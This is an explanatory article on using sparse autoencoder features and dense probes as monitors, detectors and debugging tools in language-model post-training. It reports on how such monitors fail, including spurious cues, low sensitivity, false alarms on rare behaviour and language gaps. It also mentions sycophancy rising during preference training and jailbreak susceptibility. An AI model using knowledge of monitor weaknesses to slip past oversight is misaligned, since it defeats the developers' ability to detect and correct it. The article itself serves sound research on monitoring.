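# Sparse features as monitors, reward signals and debugging tools for language-model post-training

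## What sparse features are and where post-training can use them

A large language model is a neural network that reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Its developers first pretrain it on an enormous amount of text, then put it through post-training, further stages of training that shape how it behaves as an assistant, including how it answers questions, which requests it refuses and what tone it takes. The usual training signal depends only on the model's output text, so a model can score well for reasons its developers never intended and cannot see. Sparse features give a partial view of what happens inside the model. They come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that rewrites the model's internal numbers as a short list of active components, some of which a person can recognise as a concept such as legal language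 or an apology. Researchers now use these features around post-training to flag problems, trace faults, inspect training data and supply part of the training signal.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers. Each token has a running vector, the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. An activation is the vector the model computes at one layer for one token. In a mid-sized model, it holds a few thousand numbers, which carry the information the model has so far extracted from the text.

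### Why single neurons are hard to read

In vision models, you can sometimes tell what a neuron represents by looking at which inputs activate it strongly, but this rarely works in language models. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) attributes the difficulty to polysemanticity, meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated things. It explains polysemanticity by superposition, in which a network represents far more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *n*. Using these causes a little interference between concepts, which the network can tolerate if each concept appears in few inputs. The paper demonstrates this by training small networks to compress five features into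 two dimensions. When the features were often active together, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes several neurons in real language models that each respond to the phrase "social security" and to many other inputs, so only their combination singles out the phrase. There is even less reason to read single coordinates in the residual stream, because one could rotate the whole space and undo the rotation in the layers that read from it, giving entirely different coordinates without changing the model's behavior. We therefore need a method for finding the directions that matter there.

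### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE searches for those directions using nothing but a large pile of activations. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use a version that takes three lines:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$$

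Here $x$ is an activation and $b_{\text{pre}}$ is a learned offset. The encoder $W_{\text{enc}}$ computes a score for each feature in the dictionary, which has many more features than $x$ has dimensions. The top-k rule keeps the *k* largest scores and sets the rest to zero. Each column of the decoder $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction, and the decoder adds up the directions of the kept features, each weighted by its strength in $z$. Training minimizes $\mathcal{L}$, the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction.

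Suppose activations had three numbers and the dictionary five features, with invented names. Take $k = 2$, no offset, and an encoder that simply scores each feature by the dot product of its direction with the activation. For $x = (1.28,\ 1.54,\ 1.00)$:

| Feature | Direction | Score | After top-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apology | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| French text | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 0.10 | 0 |
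| Legal language | (0, 0, 1) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Computer code | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) | 0.03 | 0 |
| Sports results | (0, −0.8, −0.6) | −1.83 | 0 |

The reconstruction is 2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 1 × (0, 0, 1) = (1.2, 1.6, 1.0), with a squared error of 0.01. The three numbers can now be read as "a strong apology, in legal language". The first coordinate alone could not have identified the apology, because apologies, French and code all change it. The example also shows interference. If the activation were (0, 0, 1), pure legal language, the code feature would score 0.8 and the top-2 rule would wrongly keep it. A trained encoder can reduce such mistakes because its weights need not equal the decoder's directions. The overlaps between directions can also be much smaller in thousands of dimensions.

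Early SAEs kept all positive scores and enforced sparsity by penalizing their total size, which also shrank scores that should have stayed large. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) uses JumpReLU, which zeroes any score below a threshold learned separately for each feature, so the number of active features can vary from token to token.

The reconstruction always loses some information, sometimes a lot. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4. When they replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstructions, its text prediction fell to the level they would expect from a model with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. A behaviour that depends on the lost information may not show up in the features.

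### Labels are hypotheses

A trained SAE produces numbered features without names. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open pipeline to name them. They run the model over 10 million tokens of text and record where each feature is active, meaning its strength is above zero. An explainer model then receives 40 short snippets with the active tokens marked and describes what they have in common. To test the description, a scorer model uses it to predict which new snippets activate the feature. The team estimates that writing the descriptions costs about $200 per million features.

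The choice of snippets affects the label a feature gets. Paulo and colleagues found that using only the strongest examples tends to give labels that are too narrow, while using examples from the whole range of strengths can give vague ones. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" scores well on a common test even though the feature doesn't fire on most uses of the word. Some labels are wrong. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a feature that picked out Italian places almost perfectly but was labelled "names of researchers and scientific authors".

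A feature with a sound label can still fail to fire on some texts that fit the label, which matters more when the feature is used as an alarm. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write new texts resembling those that activate a feature, then measured the feature's sensitivity by how often it fired on them. Of 1,347 features with very good interpretability scores, 82 fired on half the new texts or fewer. That is a small minority, but the researchers had already excluded rare features and features that failed on shortened versions of their own examples. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew.

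Features miss more of the content their labels describe when the language changes. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) selected features of Gemma 3 27B that fired on the same sentence in English and Russian and whose labels described its content. At the deepest layer tested, these features missed 7% of English paraphrases and 30% of Serbian versions. They missed Serbian in Cyrillic script more often than the same words in Latin script. A user would not be able to tell from a label such as "deception" that the feature works mostly in English.

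### Sparse features and dense probes

To build a dense probe, a researcher first chooses a concept, then collects examples with and without it and trains a small classifier on the model's activations. The simplest such classifier is logistic regression, $p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$, where $x$ is the activation, $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $w$ and $b$ are fitted to the labelled examples. The probe is called dense because it can use every number in the activation. Sparse features are learned without labelled examples and named afterwards, so they can reveal a concept that nobody thought to look for.

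When the concept is known and labels are available, the dense probe usually wins. Kantamneni and colleagues compared dense probes with SAE-based classifiers on 113 classification datasets, using labels to choose and weight the most useful SAE features. Adding the SAE-based classifiers to a set of standard ones, then picking the best on validation data, slightly lowered average performance. It also didn't help when data was scarce or classes were unbalanced, where they had expected interpretable features to help most. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) finds the same gap on synthetic activations whose true features are known, which suggests that noisy datasets don't explain it. Probes reach an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.974, against about 0.88 for the best SAE.

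The better argument for SAEs is that they help with discovery, though here too their advantage is smaller than it looks. In a dataset of human and AI writing, Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that a useful SAE feature fired mainly on punctuation, which revealed that the AI texts tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. Running an ordinary probe over a large body of other text exposed the same flaw in the dataset. The SAE's remaining advantage is that it splits an activation into many separate components, while a probe gives one score.

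Researchers use the word "feature" in different ways. Elhage and colleagues tried three definitions and committed to none. McDougall and colleagues call the entries of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) "latents" to distinguish them from the concepts they may or may not match. Others use "feature" for anything a probe can read from a model. For example, in *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) train a model to hallucinate less, but every "feature" that scores its answers is the output of a dense probe fitted to labelled data, so the result is not evidence for SAEs.

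A direction from either method can also be used to steer the model by changing its activation as it runs. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a release of SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen models, writes this as $h' = h + \alpha d$, where $h$ is the activation, $d$ is the direction and $\alpha$ is the strength, which is negative when the direction is subtracted. In one of its examples, a model slipped into Chinese while answering an English prompt. The Qwen team ranked the features active on the response, found a strong one for Chinese text and suppressed it, and the answer stayed in English. Steering tests whether a direction affects behaviour, which can't be determined from a label based on activating text.

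Most of this work depends on SAEs that others have trained. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Producing it required storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters in total. *Qwen-Scope* covers every layer of seven models, with dictionaries of roughly 32,000 to 128,000 features, of which 50 or 100 are active at a time. Researchers outside large laboratories can download either suite. Further releases are not guaranteed, however, as *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* mentions that the DeepMind team has given fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority.

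### The stages of post-training

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example responses. For a prompt $x$ and an example response $y$, it raises $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ gives to that response. The model can learn any habit the examples share, including unintended ones.

Reinforcement learning has the model write its own responses and strengthens the tendencies behind those that score well. The score often comes from a reward model, which learns from human choices between pairs of responses to predict which one people would prefer. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the standard objective:

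$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\ y \sim \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward $r$ over prompts from the dataset $\mathcal{D}$. The second, the KL penalty, grows as the model's probabilities drift from those of a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the SFT model, and $\beta$ sets its weight. The penalty keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and stops the trained model from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a fully open family of models, drops the penalty from its reinforcement learning. Developers can also replace the reward model with a fixed rule that checks the answer, a method usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (*OLMo-Detect*,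 2026). Such rules are available for mathematics and code, but not for honesty or tact.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues used the closed-form solution of the objective above to turn it into a loss on pairs, with $y_w$ the chosen and $y_l$ the rejected response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[s(y_w) - s(y_l)]\big)\big]$$

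Here $s(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ measures how far the model has raised the log-probability of a response above the reference model's.

The loss falls when the model raises the probability of the chosen response more than that of the rejected one, both relative to the reference model. Pairs that the model currently ranks incorrectly have the largest effect.

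A preference or a reward combines many qualities into one signal, so training also reinforces any trait that happens to correlate with the preferred responses. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) documents an example in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. The model's rate of sycophantic agreement, siding with the user at the expense of accuracy, more than doubled during DPO and stayed high through the reinforcement learning that followed.

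### Three meanings of "before it shows"

Internal signals are appealing in large part because they might make it possible to detect such a change early. "Early" can refer to three different moments, and evidence of detection at one is not evidence of detection at the others.

Before training, developers can use sparse features to examine the data. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) look for SAE features that separate the chosen from the rejected responses in a preference dataset, and treat each as a hypothesis about what a model will learn from it. Their analysis of Dolci, the open dataset used for Olmo 3, led them to find that the model trained on it had become less resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that talk a model out of its safeguards). A model may not learn a pattern that appears in its data, so confirming each hypothesis requires training the model.

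During training, a monitor can run on successive checkpoints and may flag a problem while ordinary tests still look normal. To support a claim of early warning, researchers need to run the monitor and the tests on the same checkpoints and show that the monitor clearly raised the alarm first. They also need an SAE that still fits the model. The Qwen team trained SAEs on versions from before post-training for six of its seven models, while McDougall and colleagues adjusted theirs on chat data for the chat-tuned Gemma models. If the model's weights have changed but the SAE hasn't been updated, a feature's activation may rise because the SAE fits less well, even if the model's behaviour is the same.

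A model computes its activations for one token before it picks the next, so a detector could in principle act before the next words are written. Not all monitors work that early. The hallucination monitor of Prasad and colleagues, which uses dense probes, locates a factual claim and then reads the activations across all of it. It therefore flags the claim only after the model has written it, though possibly before a user sees it. To keep the claim out of the text, a detector would have to fire on the tokens that lead up to it.

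## Building a detector from features

A detector is a rule that scores text for one behaviour. A trained SAE gives a developer tens of thousands of features, but building a detector from them also takes labelled examples and several choices, each of which can change the result. *Qwen-Scope* builds a toxicity classifier using the simplest option for almost every choice, which makes it a useful example.

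### From labelled examples to a rule

Building a detector starts with two sets of text, one that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't. The Qwen team took a public toxicity dataset and kept 13 languages with about 5,000 examples each, half toxic and half clean. In each language they used 4,000 examples to choose features and 1,000 to test the result. They ran Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B over the text and passed the activations from each layer through that layer's SAE.

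They then ranked the features. A feature counts as firing on an example if its strength is above zero on any token, and its score is the difference between two firing frequencies:

$$\Delta_f = P(f \text{ fires} \mid \text{toxic}) - P(f \text{ fires} \mid \text{clean})$$

For a detector made of that feature alone, the first term is its recall (the share of real cases that raise an alarm) and the second is its false-alarm rate. Raising recall by one point therefore improves the score as much as lowering the false-alarm rate by one point. A feature that fires on 95% of toxic texts and 50% of clean ones scores 0.45, as does one that fires on 47% and 2%, but the second is a far better monitor if toxic text is rare.

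Other ranking rules use more of the information. Kantamneni and colleagues rank features by the difference in their average strength between the two classes. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, use the same rule but point out that it can favour a feature with large values over one that separates the classes better, because features differ in scale. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) ranks features by the mutual information between firing and the label, and repeats the ranking inside each fold of cross-validation so that the held-out examples never influence the choice of features. This precaution matters because some features in a large dictionary can match the labels by chance. If 65,000 features each fired on a random half of all texts, about 64 of them would fire on all of five toxic examples and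 none of five clean ones.

A feature has a strength on every token, but the label usually applies to the whole text, so the token values need to be combined into one. The Qwen team take the maximum, which suits a behaviour that can appear in a single phrase, but longer texts give a feature more chances to fire by mistake. A feature that fires wrongly on 1 token in 10,000 will flag almost 10% of clean 1,000-token responses. Averaging over tokens avoids this but dilutes the signal from a single insult in a long message. Reading only the last token works if the model has carried the relevant information that far.

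The Qwen classifier then takes the top-ranked features at one layer and calls a text toxic if any of them fires anywhere in it. This OR-rule has no learned weights. In English, the best F1 score was above 0.90 for both models, and using more than a very few features helped little. Adding features to an OR-rule can only increase the number of texts it flags, including clean ones. If ten features each fired independently on 2% of clean texts, together they would flag 18% of them.

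The best results came from middle-to-late layers. The Qwen team chose the best layer by its score on the test examples, so the headline figure is slightly inflated. To avoid this, they also suggest picking the layer whose top feature has the largest $\Delta_f$ on the discovery data. That layer was usually the best one or close to it. Combining the top feature from each of several layers helped mainly in languages where no single layer did well.

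Features chosen on English text also worked well in Russian and French. They did worse in Arabic and Chinese and especially in Amharic, although the larger model narrowed the gap. With only 10% of the discovery data, the method kept about 99% of its average performance across the 13 languages. But the Qwen team did not fit a dense probe to the same examples, so we can't tell whether the method needed so few labels because it used sparse features or because toxicity is easy to detect.

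### Thresholds and rare behaviour

The Qwen classifier sets its threshold at zero, so the faintest firing counts. That may be reasonable for a test set in which half the texts are toxic, but most behaviours that developers want to monitor are much rarer. Suppose 1% of a model's responses are bad, and a detector has 90% recall and a 2% false-alarm rate. Among 10,000 responses:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
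|---|---|---|---|
| Bad responses | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Good responses | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |

At 1% prevalence, 90 of the 288 alarms are correct, so the detector has a precision of about 31% and an F1 score of 0.46. On a balanced test set, it would have a precision of 98% and an F1 score of 0.94.

Whether 31% precision is good enough depends on what happens after an alarm. Human reviewers who read the 288 flagged responses would find 90% of all the bad responses while reading 3% of the total. If each alarm instead automatically triggered a training penalty, most penalties would fall on good responses. To reach 90% precision without losing recall, the developer would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. Checking for a rate that low takes a lot of clean text. A test set with 500 clean examples, the number *Qwen-Scope* has per language, would produce half a false alarm on average.

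Many studies report AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosive positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. AUC allows comparison without choosing a threshold, but it can be close to 1 even when a detector handles rare behaviours poorly. The dense probes in *SynthSAEBench* had an average AUC of 0.9999 but still made errors, which lowered their F1 score. Tyagi and Heimersheim also report recall at a false-alarm rate of 1%, which is closer to what a monitor needs. That rate is still high for rare behaviour. If 1% of responses are bad, a detector that catches all of them will still be wrong in about half of its alarms.

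### Sparse features against dense probes

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. In their main experiment, they tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, even when a jailbreak disguised it. They also included harmless requests about harmful text, such as asking how many words it contains. The final test used different datasets, jailbreaks and types of harmless request from those in training. They expected sparse features to do best because a detector limited to a few meaningful features would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data, and so would cope better with the change.

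Instead, a dense probe on Gemma 2 9B generalized better, reaching an AUC of 0.999 on the new data. Detectors using a single sparse feature could not fit the training set. Detectors using about 20 features fit the training set and did well on similar examples, but they were clearly worse than the dense probe on the new data. Fine-tuning the SAE on chat data closed about half the gap.

Part of the problem was that the SAE had discarded useful information. When the team trained a dense probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations, the probe's AUC fell by about 0.002 on data similar to the training data and by 0.04 to 0.05 on data that differed from it. Testing only on similar data would have almost completely missed the loss.

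Kantamneni and colleagues found much the same over a wider range of tasks. Besides scarce and unbalanced data, they tried flipping some of the training labels and changing the kind of text between training and testing, and sparse features had no consistent advantage in either case. They also showed how pooling can make sparse features look better than they are. When both kinds of probe read only the last token, the sparse probe won on 2.2% of datasets. Letting it take the maximum over all tokens raised this to 19.6%, but the dense probe was still reading only one token. When the dense probe was given a learned weighting over all tokens, and each side could choose between reading one token and reading them all, the sparse probe won on only 8.7%.

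Defenders of SAEs have mostly replied that detection is the wrong test. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that the negative results all concern concepts the researcher specified in advance. An SAE's reconstruction loses information, so there is little reason to expect an SAE to improve detection. They think SAEs are better suited to questions such as which concepts predict clicks on a news headline, where the researcher doesn't know what to look for.

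In an exchange about the DeepMind post, Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected for a different reason. He thought even a perfect SAE might not beat a dense probe on new data, because the experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts. He thought it would be fairer to let a person read the feature labels and exclude features that look irrelevant. A member of the DeepMind team replied that harmful intent is a concept people care about, and that a large performance gap suggests the SAE failed to find it, whatever the reason.

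Kantamneni and colleagues had tried a version of what Marks suggests, with a language model in place of the person. They had OpenAI's o1 rank eight features by how relevant their labels were to the task, then dropped the lowest-ranked ones. This raised AUC on changed text by 0.024 on one dataset and 0.052 on another, much less than the change of text had lowered it. All of these results favour the dense probe for a developer choosing a monitor for a known behaviour, though the dispute still matters for what SAEs can become.

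The main result in favor of SAE features comes from *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025), by the interpretability company Goodfire. It describes a deployed detector for names, addresses, phone numbers and emails in messages to Rakuten's AI agents. Privacy rules out training on real customers' data, so the detector had to learn from synthetic messages and work on real ones. Goodfire ran Llama 3.1 8B alongside the main model and trained classifiers on its activations (dense probes) and on features from an SAE with 32,768 entries. The SAE-based classifier had higher recall on real messages than any of the dense probes, including ones that learned how to weight tokens. The dense probes' performance dropped much more between synthetic and real data.

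Goodfire suggests several reasons its result differs from the others. The shift from synthetic to real data may have been larger than in earlier work, its dictionary was smaller relative to the model, and it classified each token instead of whole prompts. Much of the text was also in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 8B doesn't officially support. On English text alone, sparse features beat dense probes only when Goodfire corrupted some of the training labels. A small conventional language model fine-tuned for the task matched the SAE-based classifier on one measure of recall and beat it on another. Goodfire sells this kind of work and is reporting on its own system, but it did compare against serious baselines, and Rakuten put the detector into use.

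*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a 2026 survey, argues that such positive and negative results need not conflict, because the studies differ in pooling, features, classifiers and baselines. The design in *Shaped SAEs* (2026) beats earlier SAEs on a standard benchmark but performs only marginally better than them on Kantamneni's 113 datasets. One possible explanation is that SAEs miss most of the concepts. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built synthetic activations from known features and found that three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, even though the reconstructions explained about 71% of the variance.

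### Where sparsity helps

Sparse features also make alarms easier to trace. When the Qwen classifier flags a text, a reviewer can see which feature fired, at which layer and on which token. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) compared an SAE-based probe with a dense probe on sycophancy in Gemma 2 models. The SAE-based probe was less accurate, but it put nearly all of its weight on a handful of features, while the dense probe spread small weights over the whole activation. A developer who wants to know why an alarm went off might accept the lower accuracy.

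The case for using sparse features when labels are few is weaker. The Qwen result is encouraging, but Kantamneni's team saw no average gain even with as few as two training examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim studied a situation closer to safety monitoring, with one to ten examples of the bad behaviour and plenty of ordinary text. Their probes, both sparse and dense, mostly benefited from using all the ordinary text instead of a balanced sample. For the five best probes, recall at a 1% false-alarm rate rose by an average of 9 percentage points on spam and 3 on dishonest answers. Having a language model write one new example for each real one helped about as much as doubling the number of real examples. So a detector trained on few labels can be improved without an SAE.

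Sparse features may be more useful when some of the labels are wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a single feature for ungrammatical text that often disagreed with the labels in a well-known grammar dataset. A majority vote of three language models suggested that a quarter of the labels checked were wrong. On those examples, the feature was considerably more accurate than a dense probe trained on the original labels, though the two were about equally accurate over the whole test set. SAE training didn't use the labels, so the feature was less likely to reflect their errors.

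### Detecting the wrong thing

A detector can separate two sets of text very well without detecting the behaviour it is named for. One of Smith and colleagues' best features for harmful intent seemed to respond to question marks. Their harmless examples included questions, while the harmful ones were all instructions. Because the feature was readable, they noticed the flaw and cleaned the data before running the final comparison. The cleaning probably helped the dense probe too, since it might otherwise have learned the same shortcut without anyone noticing.

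Rewards from reinforcement learning are a convenient source of labels because training already produces them. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) treated 1,000 high-reward responses from a reinforcement-learning run as good reasoning and 1,000 low-reward responses as bad reasoning. They trained an SAE on Llama 3.1 8B's activations over this text. They measured separation with the silhouette score, which is near 0 when groups overlap and near 1 when they form tight, distinct clusters. The score was 0.005 with all 16,384 features. It was 0.79 after they kept only the features that individually separated the classes and projected them into a low-dimensional map.

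The jump is partly circular, since the researchers chose features for separating the classes and then measured how well they separated them. The features may also have picked up surface differences between the classes. A boxed final answer appeared in 99% of the high-reward responses and 69% of the low-reward ones. All of the high-reward responses closed their reasoning section, compared with 83% of the low-reward ones. A classifier given only these two properties and the response's length reached an AUC of 0.70. Another, which used word frequencies and none of the model's activations, reached 0.75 on held-out text.

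Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the features mostly track whether a solution is complete. This is the most plausible reading, but the evidence doesn't isolate completeness. The 0.70 varied widely between test splits, and the word-frequency classifier performed almost as well without the words and markers associated with final answers. Other differences in wording, such as those due to the problem's topic, could also contribute. Either way, a developer who used these features to monitor reasoning quality could get an alarm for a response that ran out of space but none for a tidy solution with a wrong answer.

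*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) explains why SAEs might pick out such cues. Suppose reasoning text always contains the same cue, represented by one direction with strength 1. The reasoning itself varies from text to text, and its total squared strength of about 1 is spread over 100 directions, so each has a typical strength of 0.1. The size penalty used in early SAEs effectively subtracts a fixed amount from each strength and sets the small ones to zero. If that amount is 0.2, the cue keeps a strength of 0.8, while the reasoning keeps only about 1% of its squared strength. This is a simplified model of a trained SAE, but it shows how the penalty can preserve a word like "wait" and lose most of the reasoning around it.

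Their experiments tested whether real features behave this way. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they selected the 100 features that best separated written-out reasoning from ordinary web text. They then inserted into the web text a few of the words or phrases most strongly associated with each feature. Between 45% and 90% of the features became more active, some only slightly. In the main experiments, 23% to 66% showed a large effect.

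Next, the researchers took 248 features that had not reacted and had Gemini 3 Pro look for counterexamples. It wrote text without reasoning to activate a feature, and reworded reasoning so that the feature would not activate. It succeeded often enough that the researchers counted none of the 248 as a genuine reasoning feature. Many of the features responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "The problem asks".

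This standard is strict, and many useful detectors would fail it. A few counterexamples found by deliberate search prove that a feature can fail, but not how often it fails on normal text. Ma and colleagues also studied features one at a time, so a group of features might still track reasoning together. Their work does show that firing more on reasoning text is not enough to make something a reasoning feature.

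### Controls

Matched text, held-out domains, a control SAE and steering can each rule out a different mistaken explanation. Matching means making the two classes alike in everything except the behaviour. Tyagi and Heimersheim did this for dishonesty by keeping only questions that the model answered correctly without pressure, so that a false answer under pressure could not be due to ignorance. When close matching is impossible, a classifier that uses only the text, or only its length, gives a baseline. If it performs as well as the sparse features, their ability to separate the classes is not evidence that they capture anything beyond the text or its length.

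Testing a detector on held-out domains shows whether it depends on the source of its examples. Splitting one dataset at random doesn't show this, because both parts share its quirks. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English. When they translated the test sentences into French, its AUC was 0.64, and the feature did not fire on the French phrase at all.

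A control SAE shows whether the result depends on how the researchers trained the dictionary. Nagilla and colleagues repeated their analysis with a reward-blind SAE, which other researchers had trained on ordinary text for the same model. None of its features passed their selection threshold, and even its 50 most different features gave a silhouette score of 0.02. The original separation therefore depended on training the SAE on the selected responses. It could have come from the reward filter or just from training on that kind of text. Training another SAE on unfiltered responses would help distinguish these explanations.

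This control is still necessary when features have readable labels. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that SAEs trained on models with random weights often receive label scores similar to those of SAEs trained on trained models. A random model has learned nothing about deception or toxicity, so a high label score alone doesn't show that a feature reflects something the model has learned.

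In a steering test, Ma and colleagues amplified the three features in Gemma 3 12B that best separated reasoning from other text. The model's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 37.9% to 33.3%, 20.2% and 13.6%. The features evidently affected the model, but strengthening them did not improve its reasoning. Even a higher score would not have shown that the features represent reasoning, because a feature that makes the model write "wait" more often could also raise the score. A feature that doesn't influence the behaviour may still be enough for a monitor, as long as the two continue to occur together.

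## Signals of hallucination and sycophancy

A language model hallucinates when it states something false or unsupported as fact. Pretraining encourages this because it rewards a plausible guess at the next word, whether or not the model has learned the answer. Post-training then teaches the model to decline, at least some of the time, when it lacks the answer. Researchers have used sparse features to partly explain how a model guesses or declines, and this work suggests features that a monitor might track.

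### Known entities and the default refusal

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, tested Gemma 2 models on facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and dropped the cases in between. They read SAE features at the last token of the entity's name and ranked them by the difference in how often they fired on known and unknown entities, as the Qwen team later did for toxicity. To find general features, they scored each one by its worst result across the four types of entity. The best "known" feature fired on LeBron James and *12 Angry Men*, and the best "unknown" feature fired on an invented player, Wilson Brown, and on *20 Angry Men*. Both features fire before the model starts its answer.

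The researchers then steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B on 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the "unknown" direction made the model decline almost every time, and editing its weights so that no layer could write along that direction made refusals much rarer. Adding the "known" direction reduced refusals only slightly, but it could make the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, whom it otherwise declined to discuss. The SAEs came from the base model, so chat training seems to have built refusals on a distinction the base model already made. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The added vector was about twice as long as the activation, far outside the model's normal range.

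*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) describes a fuller mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its features come from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that approximates the computation inside the model's layers, which lets researchers estimate how strongly one feature activates or suppresses another. Declining to answer is the default, because features that fire on almost any conversation between a user and the assistant activate a group of "can't answer" features. When a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, features related to sport push the model towards naming one, but the "can't answer" features push harder towards an apology. If the question is about Michael Jordan, "known entity" and "known answer" features suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model replies "Basketball".

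Steering mostly supported this account. Strengthening the "known" features on the Batkin question made Haiku name a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. Suppressing them on the Jordan question sometimes made Haiku output words like "Underspecified". But activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Haiku decline the Jordan question, and the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' natural values. The Anthropic team takes this to mean that it has found only part of the mechanism.

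The same mechanism can explain why some hallucinations sound confident. Whether the model recognises a name is only a rough guide to whether it knows the answer. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous deep learning paper that he didn't write. Several "known" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and strongly suppressing them made the model decline to answer. Once these features have switched off the default refusal, the model gives whatever answer best fits what it has learned about Karpathy, in the same tone it would use for a fact.

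This limits what a monitor can do with the entity features alone. An alarm on the "unknown" feature would go off for Batkin, where Haiku declines anyway, and might not go off for Karpathy. The weaker activation for Karpathy suggests that a threshold on the "known" features could help, but this is only one example.

### Invented entities in long answers

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, look for the signal later, in the answer, using dense probes instead of an SAE. They had models write long, detailed answers about biographies, court cases, citations and other factual topics. Claude 4 Sonnet, with web search, then marked each name, date or reference as supported or not. If it couldn't find enough information about an entity, the entity counted as invented. A human annotator agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 labels.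 When the team planted errors in Wikipedia passages, the procedure caught 81% of them but also flagged 16% of the correct entities.

The simplest detector is a linear probe near the end of the network that scores each token as the model writes it. Because often only part of an entity is wrong, such as the last digits of "born in 2002", the training loss combines the scores of individual tokens with the highest score in each entity. A stronger version, the LoRA probe, also trains small additions to the model's weights. These can change what the model writes unless a penalty keeps the model close to the original.

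The uncertainty baselines measure how spread out the model's next-word probabilities are, how improbable its chosen words were, or how much the meaning varies when it answers the same question several times. For Llama 3.3 70B, the results were:

| Test | Best uncertainty baseline (AUC) | Linear probe (AUC) | LoRA probe (AUC) | LoRA recall at 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 72% |
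| Medical answers | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 71% |
| Trivia questions | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 95% |
| Mathematics problems | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 65% |

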